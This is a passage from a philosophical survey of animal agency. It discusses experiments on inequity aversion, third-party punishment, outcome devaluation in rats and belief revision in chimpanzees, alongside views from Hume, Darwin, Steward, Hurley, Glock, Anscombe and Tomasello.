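Blaming someone also involves thinking that he should have acted differently, and one way to look for this in animals is to treat them unfairly. In a 2003 study by Sarah Brosnan and Frans de Waal, an experimenter gave capuchin monkeys a piece of cucumber in exchange for a token. When a neighbour got a grape for the same token, the monkeys often refused to exchange or threw the cucumber at the experimenter. Brosnan and de Waal interpreted this as an aversion to inequity, meaning that the monkeys objected because the neighbour was getting more. But the monkeys might only have been disappointed to get cucumber when grapes were available.

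Ritov, Völter and colleagues (2024), in *No evidence for inequity aversion in non-human animals*, set out to separate these explanations by pooling the original data from 23 studies, with 302 animals of 18 species and 60,430 observations. They ran three comparisons:

- An animal's odds of refusing its food were about 29 per cent higher when a partner did better than it did. But the margin of error ran from a 3 per cent fall to a 72 per cent rise, so this could easily be chance.
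- The odds were about 67 per cent higher when better food was on display, whether or not a partner received it. This is unlikely to be chance.
- Among trials in which better food was on display, it made almost no difference whether a partner received it. The estimate was very close to zero, although the margin of error allowed for a moderate effect in either direction.

This is strong evidence that earlier researchers read too much into the thrown cucumber, though some species may still have a sense of fairness. Ritov and colleagues obtained data from 23 of the 30 studies that qualified. They also excluded dog experiments, which have often reported an aversion to inequity, because most of these count how many times a dog obeys before it gives up. By contrast, people in equivalent experiments object to a partner doing better, beyond any disappointment.

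Ritov and colleagues note that the monkey may be disappointed with the food, or with the experimenter, who could have handed over a grape and chose not to. Disappointment with the experimenter would be closer to resentment, even if the monkey did not think about its neighbour at all. Having a machine hand out the food could help distinguish the two, but only two of the studies did this, which was too few to tell.

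### Wrongs done to others

A person who hears that one stranger has robbed another may want the thief to suffer. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* (2023) describes experiments in which adults gave up something of their own to punish a wrongdoer even when they believed he would never find out he had been punished. The punishment could not teach him anything, so they presumably thought he deserved it.

In *No third-party punishment in chimpanzees*, Riedl, Jensen and colleagues (2012) looked for the same motive in thirteen chimpanzees, who took turns as victim, thief and onlooker in three cages around a central space. The victim worked food down to the bottom of a puzzle box. The thief could then pull a rope to drag it away, and the onlooker could pull another rope to open a trapdoor, so that the thief lost the food too. The onlooker could never get the food. Onlookers opened the trapdoor no more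 often after a theft than when the experimenter took the food away, even if the victim was a close relative. Dominant chimpanzees did punish the thief when the stolen food was their own.

De Waal was not persuaded that chimpanzees lack the capacity. He told National Geographic that wild chimpanzees can seldom take away another's food without getting it for themselves, so the task may have meant little to them. Yamamoto (2021), in *“Unwilling” versus “Unable”*, argues more generally that chimpanzees often do not do things they are able to do. In one of his experiments, chimpanzees could pick the tool a partner needed from seven objects, but mostly handed it over only when the partner asked.

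Observations of groups have found a few possible cases of punishment on another's behalf. Scientific American's *Like Humans, Chimps Reward Cooperation and Punish Freeloaders* describes 94 hour-long sessions in which a small group of chimpanzees had to cooperate for food. A third chimpanzee, usually a dominant one, intervened 14 times. *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* gives the figure as 14 out of 175 observations and considers it little evidence of such punishment. High-ranking chimpanzees also break up fights. *Impartial Third-Party Interventions in Captive Chimpanzees* (2012) found that they did so more often when the group was unstable, which suggests that they wanted the fighting to stop, whoever had started it. Bonobos may not even take the victim's side. In *Bonobos prefer individuals that hinder others*, Krupenye and Hare (2018) showed 24 bonobos animated figures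 that helped or hindered another figure. The bonobos preferred the hinderers, perhaps because they seemed dominant and so would make useful allies.

Strawson considered a person who resents injuries to himself but feels nothing about injuries to anyone else. He called such a person "a kind of moral solipsist" and doubted that one could exist, because he thought that people make the same demand for goodwill on behalf of others as they make for themselves. The dominant chimpanzees in Riedl's experiment behaved much as a moral solipsist would. If they really are indifferent to other victims, a chimpanzee that punishes the thief of its own food may only be protecting its future meals rather than resenting a wrong.

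## The view that human and animal action differ by degree

Some philosophers think that human action and animal behaviour differ only in degree, because some animal behaviour partly resembles human action. A dominant chimpanzee that punishes those who steal its own food, but ignores theft from others, does part of what people do when they blame someone. An ape that helps a man differently when he is mistaken may be doing some of what people do when they think about each other's beliefs.

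### Hume and Darwin on continuity

The Scottish philosopher David Hume argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) that animals are "endow'd with thought and reason as well as men". Suppose a woman burns her hand on a stove and keeps away from it the next day because she now associates it with pain. A dog that burns its nose on the stove also keeps away. Hume thought that similar behaviour must have a similar cause, so the dog must also associate the stove with pain.

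The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that this argument depends on what Hume meant by belief and reason. He took a belief to be a lively idea that past experience brings to mind, and reason to be a disposition to associate such ideas. One objection is that someone looking down a railway line can close her eyes and vividly picture the rails meeting without believing they do. Another is that similar behaviour can have different causes, since a toy robot dog may behave like a real one. The second objection is weaker in the case of real dogs, which share much of their anatomy and ancestry with people.

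Charles Darwin, who believed that humans and other animals share ancestors, held in *The Descent of Man* (1871) that the mental difference between humans and the higher animals is great, but is one of degree and not of kind. He thought the gap in mental power between a lamprey and an ape was wider than the gap between an ape and a person, and was filled by countless intermediate forms. He considered the moral sense the most important difference between people and other animals, but thought that any animal with strong social instincts would acquire one if its intellect became about as well developed as ours.

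Hume and Darwin mainly compared human and animal minds. To extend their view to action, a philosopher also has to say what action requires. Helen Steward and Fred Dretske set less demanding requirements than Davidson did. Susan Hurley, Hans-Johann Glock and others keep the link between action and reasons but deny that a creature needs language to act for a reason.

### Steward on settling

Steward thinks that an agent is a creature with the power to settle how its body moves. Steward lists four features of an agent:

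1. It can move its body, or parts of it.
2. It has some kind of subjective point of view.
3. It has at least simple mental states, such as wanting, perceiving and trying.
4. It settles some of its body's movements, so nothing beforehand made exactly those movements inevitable.

In The Philosophers' Magazine, Steward explains the fourth feature with a medieval distinction between one-way and two-way powers. Copper sulphate's power to dissolve in water is one-way, because under the right conditions it has to dissolve. A woman's power to raise her arm is two-way, because she can also leave it where it is. Steward thinks many animals have two-way powers too. Instinct gives a dog its general goals, but the dog can settle whether to urinate now or chase a thrown stick. A spider has fewer options, though it may still settle where to build its web.

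An agent of this kind need not have beliefs. If a cockerel suddenly crosses the farmyard, we might say that it saw a dog, wanted shade or was trying to get nearer to the hens. We can describe seeing, wanting and trying without a "that" clause, so Steward can count animals as agents even if they have no beliefs.

She supports this with research on infants. In a 1995 experiment, Elizabeth Spelke and colleagues showed seven-month-olds an object moving towards a second object and stopping short of it, and the second object then moving off. The infants looked longer at this than when the objects touched, as though surprised that something could start moving without a push. They showed no such surprise when people replaced the objects. In another experiment, György Gergely and colleagues showed twelve-month-olds a small circle jumping over an obstacle to reach a large circle. After the researchers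 removed the obstacle, the infants looked longer if the small circle still jumped than if it went straight across. They seemed to expect it to take the most efficient route to its goal.

Steward holds that children begin to attribute beliefs no earlier than the middle of their second year. The fifteen-month-olds who seemed to expect a person to act on a false belief may have begun sooner, but they were still much older than Spelke's infants. *The Priority of Intentional Action* also draws on child development to argue that the concept of acting intentionally comes before the concept of intending.

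Steward thinks adults keep the idea of an agent they had as young children, rather than replacing it with a richer one. She borrows an example from Wittgenstein. We say that a cock calls the hens by crowing, but the scene looks quite different if we imagine that the sound moves the hens by physical causation alone. This is good evidence about how people see animals, but weaker evidence that animals are agents, since Gergely's infants saw a goal in the movements of a circle on a screen. Steward accepts that we can be wrong about particular creatures, and says she aims less to prove that animals are agents than to show how hard it is for us not to see them that way.

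The fourth feature is the most controversial. If earlier events fixed every step a cow takes across a field, then by Steward's definition the cow is not an agent, and the same would be true of the farmer. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett avoids this problem by asking whether treating a thing as having beliefs and goals helps us predict what it will do. Steward retells his joking example of a lectern. We could predict that it will stay put by supposing it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to remain there, but we already knew it would stay put. Treating a cow as having beliefs and goals does help us predict what it will do. Dennett's test draws no sharp line, because treating something as an agent can be more or less useful. On Steward's view, a creature either settles something or settles nothing, though some creatures can settle much more than others.

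Steward is persuaded by Matthew Boyle's reading of Aristotle, on which reason transforms animal life much as animal life transforms plant life. She therefore does not see human action as only a more complicated version of what cows do. A cow and a farmer may both be agents, but the farmer's ability to justify what he does makes his agency very different.

### Dretske on learned representation

Dretske, another American philosopher, asked when something inside a creature explains its behaviour because of what it represents. His answer, which he developed in *Explaining Behavior* (1988) and later essays, depends on learning. In one of his examples, a bird eats a poisonous monarch butterfly and vomits. The next day it sees a viceroy, a harmless butterfly that looks much the same, and leaves it alone. Something in the bird's brain responds to butterflies that look like this, and experience has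 given that response control over the bird's behaviour. Dretske held that what the bird represents therefore helps to explain why it avoids the viceroy.

He contrasted this with a thermostat, which switches on a boiler because an engineer wired it to, and with a plant whose flowers change colour during the summer because natural selection favoured the change. Neither learned its behaviour from what had happened to it. By the same reasoning, Steward's nest-building bird, which gathers moss before it has ever laid an egg, would not yet be acting on something it had learned to represent.

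Associative learning is enough to meet Dretske's requirement. The bird need not expect to be sick again, or think about the future at all. Korsgaard already credits animals with learned responses, so she could accept everything Dretske says about the bird and still deny that it governs itself by reasons. Dretske's account is therefore more useful for separating learned action from instinct than for showing that people and birds act in the same way.

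### Hurley on islands of rationality

René Descartes thought that reason was "a universal instrument which can be used in all kinds of situations". He noticed that many animals are skilled at some things and hopeless at others, and took this to show that they do not act through reason at all. Hurley concludes instead that an animal may have reasons in one part of its life and be unable to use similar ones elsewhere, so it lives on what she calls "islands of practical rationality".

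Hurley raises the possibility of a monkey that has seen A dominate B and B dominate C, but has never seen A and C together. It works out that A outranks C and uses this to get what it wants, but it cannot work out that one tree has more fruit than another by comparing each with a third. If such a monkey exists, it can act for a reason that depends on rank without having a general concept of "more than" that it could apply to fruit.

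Hurley sets two requirements for the reason to be the monkey's own. The monkey must be able to pursue one end in several ways, or use the same means for different ends. It must also be able to make mistakes, so that pursuing one goal badly is different from pursuing another goal well. A thermostat meets a simple form of the first requirement by adjusting its output to reach a target, but Hurley thinks that this alone gives us no grounds for saying that it has made a mistake. Animals control their behaviour through more complex systems, and evolution has given those systems functions that they can fail to fulfil. She admits that this argument is not conclusive, but points out that philosophers also find it hard to say what makes something a mistake in people.

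People's reasoning depends on context too. In a test by the psychologist Peter Wason, the experimenter lays out four cards showing D, F, 3 and 7, and asks which ones to turn over to check the rule that a card with D on one side has 3 on the other. The answer is D and 7, because only those cards could break the rule. Between 90 and 95 per cent of people get it wrong. They do much better when the rule says that anyone who takes a benefit must meet a requirement, for example that anyone drinking beer must be over eighteen. Hurley thinks that people differ from other animals in having the more general ability, even when they fail to use it, and that language provides "bridges" between the islands.

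Some animals may also be able to apply a rule to new cases. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes honeybees that learned to fly down the corridor whose colour matched the room they had entered through. When the researchers used smells instead, the bees chose the matching smell without further training. If they had learned a rule about sameness, they could apply it to something new, which Descartes thought animals could not do. But a person can apply the word "same" far more widely.

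Hurley describes all this in terms of intentions and reasons. Sterelny, in *Charting control-space*, agrees with her that there are many possibilities between intentional agents and creatures of habit, but doubts that everyday psychological concepts are the best way to describe them. A bee might control its behaviour flexibly even if it isn't useful to describe it as acting for a reason.

### Glock on facts as reasons

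Stoecker and Glock both take reasons to be facts, but Stoecker concluded that animals cannot act in the strict sense, while Glock concludes that many of them can. If a woman's reason for taking her umbrella is the fact that it is raining, and not the fact that she believes it is raining, she can act for that reason without thinking about her own beliefs. A dog that runs to the kitchen because its owner has filled its bowl may do the same. In *Agency, Intelligence and Reasons in Animals* (2019), Glock distinguishes acting for reasons from reflecting on them, and argues that higher animals can act for reasons.

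Keil, in *Beyond Assimilationism and Differentialism*, objects that a fact cannot move an agent who is unaware of it. A man who doesn't notice that someone has trodden on his toes has no motive for treading on theirs. Glock allows for this by saying that agents act in the light of the facts as they see them, but Keil thinks this brings Glock very close to the older view that reasons are what the agent believes and wants. Glock could answer that a dog only has to see its bowl, which may not require a belief.

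Keil's second objection is that a fact becomes a reason only when somebody takes it to count for or against doing something. People do this when they ask for and give reasons. Other animals do not, so Keil treats the ability to give reasons as central to the difference between them. This seems right about justifying an action, but acting for a reason may come before the ability to justify it. A two-year-old who carries her shoes to the door has a reason, but she cannot yet defend her decision. Keil could reply that she is learning to, but that describes a later ability rather than what she is doing now.

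In *Animals, thoughts and concepts*, Glock (2000) holds that animals without language can have simple thoughts, but he rejects the view that those thoughts differ from ours only in degree.

### Arruda and Povinelli on unreflective action

The philosopher Caroline Arruda and the psychologist Daniel Povinelli begin by pointing out how little people reflect on what they do. A man baking a cake may stop to consider whether a cane or a broken fly swatter would be better for getting the flour down from a high shelf. A woman who jumps at a loud noise has no reason for jumping. A driver who arrives home with almost no memory of the journey falls between these cases. She stopped at the red lights and avoided the pedestrians, so her driving was not a reflex, but she did not consider her reasons for any of it. Arruda and Povinelli call such actions "reason-directed" and think that much of what people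 do, including stirring soup and watering flowers, is like this.

They argue that chimpanzees can act in this way too. A chimpanzee can prefer one thing to another, keep track of facts that affect whether it gets what it wants, and direct its body accordingly. In one of their examples, experimenters swapped a heavy box for a light one, and a chimpanzee named Megan lifted it too high and then corrected herself. This shows that she expected a heavier box. But a person can make the same mistake without having thought about the weight, so the lift is only modest evidence that Megan was acting for a reason.

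Korsgaard would say that the driver differs from Megan because the driver could have reflected on her reasons. Arruda and Povinelli accept that chimpanzees may lack this ability, but they see chimpanzee agency as a variant suited to the problems chimpanzees face, not a defective version of ours. If they are right, a person and a chimpanzee may sometimes act in much the same way, even though only the person could have stopped to question the action.

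They also criticise Hurley, arguing that on her view a chimpanzee that cannot transfer what it has learned from one tool to another would not be an agent. This seems to misread her. Hurley says that only creatures with full concepts can apply reasons freely across contexts, but that an animal can act for a reason without this ability. Niederl and Virányi report that a growing number of philosophers think some animals respond to reasons in the same sense as people do, or a very similar one.

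### Anscombe's cat

Anscombe defined intentional actions by a question that only people can answer, yet she thought animals have intentions. In *Intention*, she describes a cat that crouches and slinks along with its eyes fixed on a bird. If asked why it is moving like that, we can say it is stalking the bird. This gives a wider description of what the cat is doing, as the answers did for the man at the pump. We accept this answer because the cat can see the bird and because of what it does if it catches one.

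A cat stalking a bird has an intention that it cannot express. A person can say "I'm going to catch that bird" while sitting still, but the cat's movements are only part of the stalking. Anscombe thought that calling these movements an expression of the cat's intention would be like saying that a car's stalling expresses that it is about to stop. As with Malcolm's dog, it is also hard to say under which descriptions the cat acts intentionally.

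Some of Anscombe's readers think she believed that language changes what it is to have an intention, although her view looks like one on which people have what cats have, plus the ability to talk about it. *An Anscombean Approach to Animal Agency* adapts her theory to animals while keeping a fundamental difference between what they do and the self-conscious actions of mature human beings. On this reading, the word "intention" applies to both the cat and the man at the pump, but the man's knowledge of what he is doing is part of his intention rather than an addition to it.

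### Tomasello's stages

In *The Evolution of Agency* (2022), Michael Tomasello gives a graded account of agency that still includes a distinctively human step. He holds that an agent pursues goals, decides how to reach them in its present situation, and monitors how well it is doing. He describes four types of agency, each of which appeared in a different group of our ancestors. emptywheel's *Free Will, Agency, And Evolution* lists the living animals he uses as models, and Econlib's *Cooperation Requires Large Brains* summarises what each type adds.

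| Type of agency | First appeared in | Living model | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directed | Early vertebrates | Lizards | Pursuing goals, and not only reacting to stimuli |
| Intentional | Early mammals | Squirrels | Changing strategy to reach a goal |
| Rational | Early great apes | Great apes | Predicting what others will do from one's own tendencies |
| Socially normative | Early humans | Children and adults | Working with others towards a joint goal |

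Readers from philosophy can misunderstand Tomasello's labels. He calls squirrels intentional agents because they can try another way to reach a nut, and apes can be rational in his sense without meeting Korsgaard's much more demanding standard.

emptywheel's *Socially Normative Agency* illustrates the human step by comparing chimpanzees that hunt monkeys with three-year-old children. After a kill, the chimpanzees all grab what meat they can, whether or not they took part in the hunt. Children given a task that needs two people will agree to work together. The claim about meat conflicts with the observations from the Taï Forest, where chimpanzees that did more in the hunt got more to eat. The children's agreement is a better illustration, because each child can hold the other to it.

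Tomasello has since applied a similar scheme to child development. In *Agency and Cognitive Development*, he argues that infants pursue goals from birth, become intentional agents at nine to twelve months, and grasp norms at three to four years. They also begin to act jointly with others at nine to twelve months, well before they can reflect on their own thinking. If so, what distinguishes humans from apes may change how children develop from their first year, rather than add a final layer to what apes can do. This is closer to Boyle's idea that reason transforms the rest of an animal's life.

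### Small steps and large differences

Evolution in small steps does not show that people and animals differ only in degree. Keil compares the question with an ancient puzzle about baldness. Losing one hair never seems to make a man bald, yet a bald man and a man with thick hair are clearly different. Similarly, there may be no particular day on which a child first acts for a reason, but an adult can do so and a newborn cannot. Keil adds that Glock faces the same difficulty, because Glock credits animals with reasons only if their behaviour is flexible enough, and there will be borderline cases wherever he sets the threshold.

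Keil thinks that nobody has explained how a difference in kind would differ from a very large difference in degree, and that until someone does, it is ill-defined to ask which of the two separates human from animal action. If we say that two creatures differ in kind when one has a capacity the other lacks entirely, the answer depends on how we describe the capacity. People and chimpanzees differ in degree if the capacity is communication, but in kind if it is writing letters, which only people do.

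A difference of degree can also be large enough to matter. If a chimpanzee could commit itself to a plan for ten minutes and a person can do so for twenty-five years, only the person can take out a mortgage. An explanation of why people have banks may then need to include how long people can keep to a plan, even if humans have no unique capacities.

Defenders of continuity can accept all this and still say that Darwin's view is the better starting point for research. If human capacities developed gradually, it makes sense to look for simpler forms of them in other animals, and the experiments on what apes understand about false beliefs may have found one. Keil would point out that no other animal seems to have any form of science, law, religion or poetry, for example. He remarks that no other animal has ever wondered about human rights, though people wonder about animal rights. However, people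 built up science and law together over many generations, and a person who grew up alone would invent very little of either. Keil's examples are therefore better evidence that human and animal ways of life differ than that one person's action differs from one animal's.

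## Whether animals act for reasons: experiments on rats and chimpanzees

People readily attribute beliefs and desires to almost anything that moves. A dog that runs to the kitchen when its owner fills its bowl seems to want food and to believe that there is some in the bowl, but we may also say that a sunflower turns towards the sun because it wants the light. In *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (1995), the psychologists Heyes and Dickinson mention sunflowers to argue that such explanations are not credible until someone can say when they would be wrong. They had proposed a way to do this in *The Intentionality of Animal Action* (1990).

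They held that an animal's act is intentional only if it depends on a belief that the act brings about a certain outcome and a desire for that outcome. Experimenters can test for each by changing it and watching what the animal does. A woman who rings a doorbell to see her friend will stop if she learns that the bell is broken or if she no longer wants to see her friend. If she went on ringing in either case, we would doubt that she was ringing to see her friend. Unlike Anscombe's question "Why?", these tests don't require an answer in words.

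### Rats and the spoiled pellet

Psychologists test for the desire by outcome devaluation, which means putting an animal off something it has learned to work for. In 1981 Adams and Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets. Then, away from the lever, they let the rats eat the pellets and injected them with lithium chloride, which made them ill. After a few rounds, the rats ate fewer pellets. Finally, the researchers gave the rats the lever again, but pressing it no longer produced pellets.

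The rats pressed less than others that had eaten the same pellets and had the same illness, but at separate times. Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, explains why the researchers give no food in the last stage. If the lever still delivered pellets, a rat might press less because pressing had brought it something nasty. Without pellets, it has to combine two things it learned separately, that pressing brings pellets and that pellets are bad. Since nothing unpleasant has ever followed a press, the press cannot be just a movement that past rewards have stamped in, and the rat seems to have the pellet in mind when it presses.

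The rats that were ill at separate times help to rule out the possibility that illness simply makes a rat do less of everything. A gentler method, letting the animal eat its fill, also helps. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice worked for a drink of one flavour. Before one test they had 45 minutes to fill up on that flavour, and before another they filled up on a different one. Mice with limited training pressed less after filling up on the flavour they had worked for, although they had drunk about as much on both days.

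An animal can also fail the test because it lacks experience with the reward. A researcher might expect rats trained while hungry to value sugar water differently once they are thirsty, and so to change how much they work for it. In the late 1980s, Dickinson and Dawson found that rats did this only if they had already tried sugar water and food pellets while thirsty. A researcher who didn't know this could have concluded that the inexperienced rats' behaviour was not intentional, when they just hadn't learned what sugar water is like when they are thirsty. Heyes and Dickinson therefore advise caution about negative results, though they think people are generally much too slow to give up explanations in terms of beliefs and desires.

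### When pressing becomes a habit

Rats that have had a lot of practice pressing a lever for food pellets may keep pressing it after the pellets have made them ill, even though they would refuse a pellet if offered one. By Heyes and Dickinson's test, their pressing is no longer intentional. People do something similar when they flick a light switch during a power cut they know about.

In 1985 Dickinson argued that pressing becomes a habit when a rat settles into a steady rhythm and no longer notices that pressing more brings more food, and that the amount of practice does not matter in itself. Bouton's laboratory found that practice alone could have surprisingly little effect. Its rats could earn pellets only while a tone was sounding. After 66 sessions and about 1,054 rewarded presses, they still pressed less once the pellets had made them ill, so pressing had not become a habit. Rats that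 can press at any time may form a habit after about 360 rewarded presses. The rats trained with the tone seem to have differed because many of the tones ended without a reward. When the researchers made sure that every tone brought at least one pellet, the rats did form a habit.

Bouton argues that animals pay less attention to what they are doing when the reward is certain. He also reviews evidence that an unexpected reward or a change of surroundings can make a habitual action goal-directed again, so the rat still knows what the lever is for.

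The test therefore classifies individual acts rather than species. The same rat may press a lever for a reason in its first week and out of habit some weeks later, and a commuter's drive home becomes habitual in much the same way. Excluding rats because they have habits would mean excluding much human action too.

Davidson would still deny that the rat has a belief, because it has no concept of belief. But then he would have to explain what else combines with the rat's dislike of the pellets to make it stop pressing. A more cautious sceptic could say that the rat only associates pressing with pellets, which is how Bouton himself describes it, without believing that pressing causes them to appear. Heyes and Dickinson's other test is meant to determine whether an animal is acting on a causal belief of this kind.

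### Chicks that chased their food

If an animal approaches food because it believes that this will get it the food, it should stop when approaching makes the food go away. Hershberger (1986), in *An approach through the looking-glass*, tested this with forty hungry chicks. He put each chick in a long, narrow alley with a familiar food cup. Whenever the chick moved, the cup moved in the same direction. For half the chicks, the cup moved twice as far as they did, so walking towards it drove it away and walking away from it brought it closer. For the others, it moved half as far, so they could still reach it by walking towards it, but had to go further than usual.

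Each chick had ten trials a day for ten days, with a minute per trial to reach the cup. In one version the walls of the alley moved with the cup, and in the other only the cup moved.

| | Cup moved twice as far | Cup moved half as far |
|---|---|---|
| Walls and cup moved | 22% of trials successful | 94% |
| Only the cup moved | 35% | 99% |

When Hershberger let the cup stand still at the end, nearly every chick walked straight to it.

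Some of the chicks did learn to walk away from the food. When only the cup moved, nine of the ten learned to do this for a while by heading for a piece of glitter tape that marked where the cup would meet them. Then they began to turn round too early and lunge at the cup, and did worse. In the other version, one chick learned to sidestep towards the tape without looking at the cup, and it succeeded on 54 of its last 60 trials. Whenever it lowered its head too soon, it chased the cup away as the other chicks did.

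Heyes and Dickinson took behaviour like this as evidence against a belief that approaching gets food. Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff replied that the chicks did get the food about 30 per cent of the time, which might be enough to sustain the belief. Heyes and Dickinson answered with the case of a pigeon that had learned to expect food after a small visual signal and pecked at the signal whenever it appeared. The experimenters then made pecking cancel the food. The pigeon kept pecking for a while, got nothing, and eventually stopped. Once it stopped, food followed the signal again, and the pigeon went back to pecking. It went through this cycle twice in forty trials.

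This is a good answer for pigeons. The bird started pecking again because of food it had earned by *not* pecking, which ought to have weakened any belief that pecking brings food. The chicks are less clear. Hershberger thought that a chick chooses what to approach and its legs then do the rest automatically. If so, the chicks may have lacked control over their legs rather than a belief about what would work. Similarly, someone learning to reverse a car with a trailer may know that he has to steer the "wrong" way but still steer the other way when the trailer drifts. The chicks were also no more than two weeks old and had hardly walked before, so we can learn little from the experiment about what a hen can do.

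Allen and Bekoff also objected that such tests ignore the conditions in which a species evolved. Heyes and Dickinson replied that the two kinds of behaviour are hardest to tell apart in natural conditions. In a farmyard, food doesn't retreat from a chick that walks towards it, so a chick that approaches food automatically looks as sensible as one that knows what it is doing. An alley like Hershberger's, where food does retreat, can tell them apart.

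### Changing one's mind about a box

Rats that stop pressing show that their behaviour depends on what they have learned. A reasoner should also change its beliefs when the evidence changes, and give more weight to good evidence than to bad. *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs* (Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of this at a sanctuary on Ngamba Island in Uganda. In the basic set-up, the researchers hid food in one of two boxes and gave a chimpanzee a clue to where it was. The chimpanzee chose a box, got a second clue that favoured the other box, and could then choose again.

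The first two experiments varied the order in which chimpanzees received a strong clue and a weak one. 404 Media's *Chimps Are Capable of Human-Like Rational Thought, Breakthrough Study Finds* gives seeing the food as an example of a strong clue and hearing it rattle as a weak one. *The evolution of rationality* says rattling could also be the strong clue, with crumbs near a box as the weak one. *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees*, the abstract of a 2026 conference talk on this research, reports that fifteen chimpanzees changed their choice more often when the weak clue came first, in both the first experiment (χ² = 14.03, p < .001) and the second (χ² = 20.52, p < .001). If the order of the clues had made no difference, differences this large would be expected in fewer than one in a thousand such experiments.

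A chimpanzee could do this by following the stronger clue and forgetting the other. The third experiment made this explanation less likely. ScienceAlert reports that the researchers added a third box with no clue, then took away the box with the strong clue. The chimpanzees mostly chose the box with the weak clue over the one with none, so they had kept the weak clue in mind. The fourth experiment compared new weak evidence with weak evidence that only repeated what the chimpanzee already had. An animal that just counted clues would treat the two alike. Briefly's *The evolution of rationality* reports that the chimpanzees followed the evidence in about 80 per cent of cases across all five experiments.

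The fifth experiment, with twenty-two chimpanzees, is the most interesting for philosophers because the new information was about the first clue. In one version, a chimpanzee saw what looked like food through blurry glass and chose that box. The experimenter then revealed a screen with a picture of an apple glued to it, which could explain what the chimpanzee had seen. In the control condition, the screen was transparent, so the chimpanzee still had reason to think it had seen food. In the other version, the chimpanzee chose a box because it rattled, and the experimenter revealed either a stone, which could have made the noise, or a leaf, which could not.

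The chimpanzees switched boxes more often after the picture or the stone than after the clear screen or the leaf (χ² = 16.27, p < .001). The effect was much the same for sight and sound (χ² = 0.11, p = .743 for the difference). The researchers had registered their predictions in advance, but Jan Engelmann, one of the team, told Scientific American that none of them had expected the chimpanzees to succeed (*Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do*).

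The 2026 talk added a social experiment, also with twenty-two chimpanzees. Each chimpanzee chose a box, with or without evidence, and then a competitor chose the other one. The chimpanzee could see whether the competitor had evidence, even if it could not see what the evidence was. Chimpanzees switched boxes more often if they had only guessed and their competitor had good evidence than if they had the good evidence and their competitor was guessing (z = 2.02, p = .043).

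This result is weaker than the others because its p-value is just under the usual limit of .05, and because the two situations differ in what the chimpanzee knows as well as in what the competitor knows. A chimpanzee that ignored its competitor, but abandoned guesses more readily than choices based on evidence, would produce the same pattern. To show that the competitor's evidence matters, researchers would have to vary it while keeping the chimpanzee's own evidence the same.

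### What the stone shows

Schleihauf and colleagues conclude that chimpanzees "metacognitively evaluate conflicting pieces of evidence within a reflective process". Metacognition is thinking about one's own thinking, so the claim is that chimpanzees are aware of their reasons as well as sensitive to evidence.

Melis and Monsó (2023) had already argued in *Are Humans the Only Rational Animals?* that an experiment like the one with the stone could support such a claim. They imagine a thirsty gazelle that sees no predators at a waterhole and takes it to be safe. When a bush rustles, she changes her mind and runs. The rustle is evidence about predators, but she can respond to it without thinking about evidence. The chimpanzees in the first two experiments may have been doing something similar, though they were better at weighing one clue against another.

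Some information bears on how good the evidence for a belief is. Niederl and Virányi (2026), in *Animal rationality through higher-order reasons*, give the example of Amy, who says that it is going to rain. If I learn that Amy is unreliable, I should not rely on her forecast, but I have learned nothing about the weather. Philosophers call this an undermining defeater, whereas seeing a clear sky would be an overriding one. Melis and Monsó argue that to respond to an undermining defeater, a creature must identify something as evidence and judge how good it is. These are the two marks of reflection that they take from Korsgaard.

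Niederl and Virányi are sympathetic to this argument but think the experiments do not yet support it. Melis and Monsó had cited a study in which a person pointed dogs to food, then sometimes to an empty container, and then to food again. The dogs became less willing to follow her, but they followed a new person. Perhaps they thought the first person was unreliable, but her pointing had also disappointed them, and they may just have lost interest in it. More generally, Niederl and Virányi argue that if an animal learns that a source is unreliable through repeated disappointment, the disappointments alone may explain its later reluctance.

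They think much the same complaint applies to the chimpanzees, because the new evidence overrode the old instead of undermining it. Suppose a woman hears a knock and thinks her sister has arrived, then looks out and sees a loose shutter banging in the wind. She may stop expecting her sister simply because she thinks the shutter made the noise, without also thinking that her evidence was poor. A chimpanzee that sees the stone could likewise think that the box holds a stone and not an apple, and go to the other box.

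The stone does not strictly rule out food, since a box can hold both, so it is at least partly an undermining defeater. The leaf shows that the chimpanzees were not put off by just any object that came out of the box. They seem to have worked out what could have made the noise, unless they learned over repeated trials to choose the other box after seeing a stone. Their first trials would be the best evidence on this. But even a chimpanzee that understands exactly what made the noise is thinking about boxes, stones and apples, and not necessarily about its reasons for choosing a box.

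Engelmann finds it "very hard to explain the chimps' behavior without appealing to some notion of reflection". Christopher Krupenye, who was not involved in the study, agrees that chimpanzees have a rather complex awareness, but leaves open what they have in mind, which might be mostly pictures. The experiments are strong evidence that chimpanzees weigh evidence, but much weaker evidence that they know they are doing it. Their behaviour fits a formal model of rational belief revision, but this doesn't establish that they reflect, because people's eyes and brains also combine several clues to distance, and give more weight to the better ones, without the person thinking about any of them.

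### Experiments that could separate the readings

Researchers could make progress by letting a chimpanzee discover that a source is unreliable without being misled by it. Niederl and Virányi suggest using social learning in place of testimony. A chimpanzee that had never followed a certain person's pointing might watch another chimpanzee ignore it. If the observer then ignored her the first time she gave it a clue, past disappointment could not explain this. Simple copying still could, so it would help if the clue were of a new kind, in a different game. Melis and Monsó also think the first encounter in a new setting is what matters.

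Niederl and Virányi also propose a test of action, in which an animal can fetch food through either a transparent tunnel or an opaque one. Normally the difference between the tunnels doesn't matter, but if a competitor is watching, the animal has a reason to take the opaque one. The animal would learn about the food, the tunnels and the competitor in three separate stages, then face all three together for the first time. If it chose the opaque tunnel only when the competitor was watching, it could not be repeating something that had worked before.

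That would rule out a learned association between the tunnel and success, but perhaps not much else. Chimpanzees are already known to take food that a dominant ape cannot see. A chimpanzee that chose the opaque tunnel might think only "he won't see me in there", which is a thought about the competitor. Niederl and Virányi can count this as recognising a reason, because they require only that the animal be competently drawn to whatever the facts favour. Korsgaard requires the animal to be aware of its reason as a reason, so she would ask why this chimpanzee qualifies.

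Korsgaard leaves it to observation to settle which animals are rational, so if chimpanzees do turn out to reflect on their evidence, she would have to accept that they have part of the capacity she describes. But her account of human action depends mainly on another part, the ability to question one's purposes. In all of these experiments, the chimpanzee wants the food throughout and only has to find out where it is, so nothing leads it to ask whether it should take the food.

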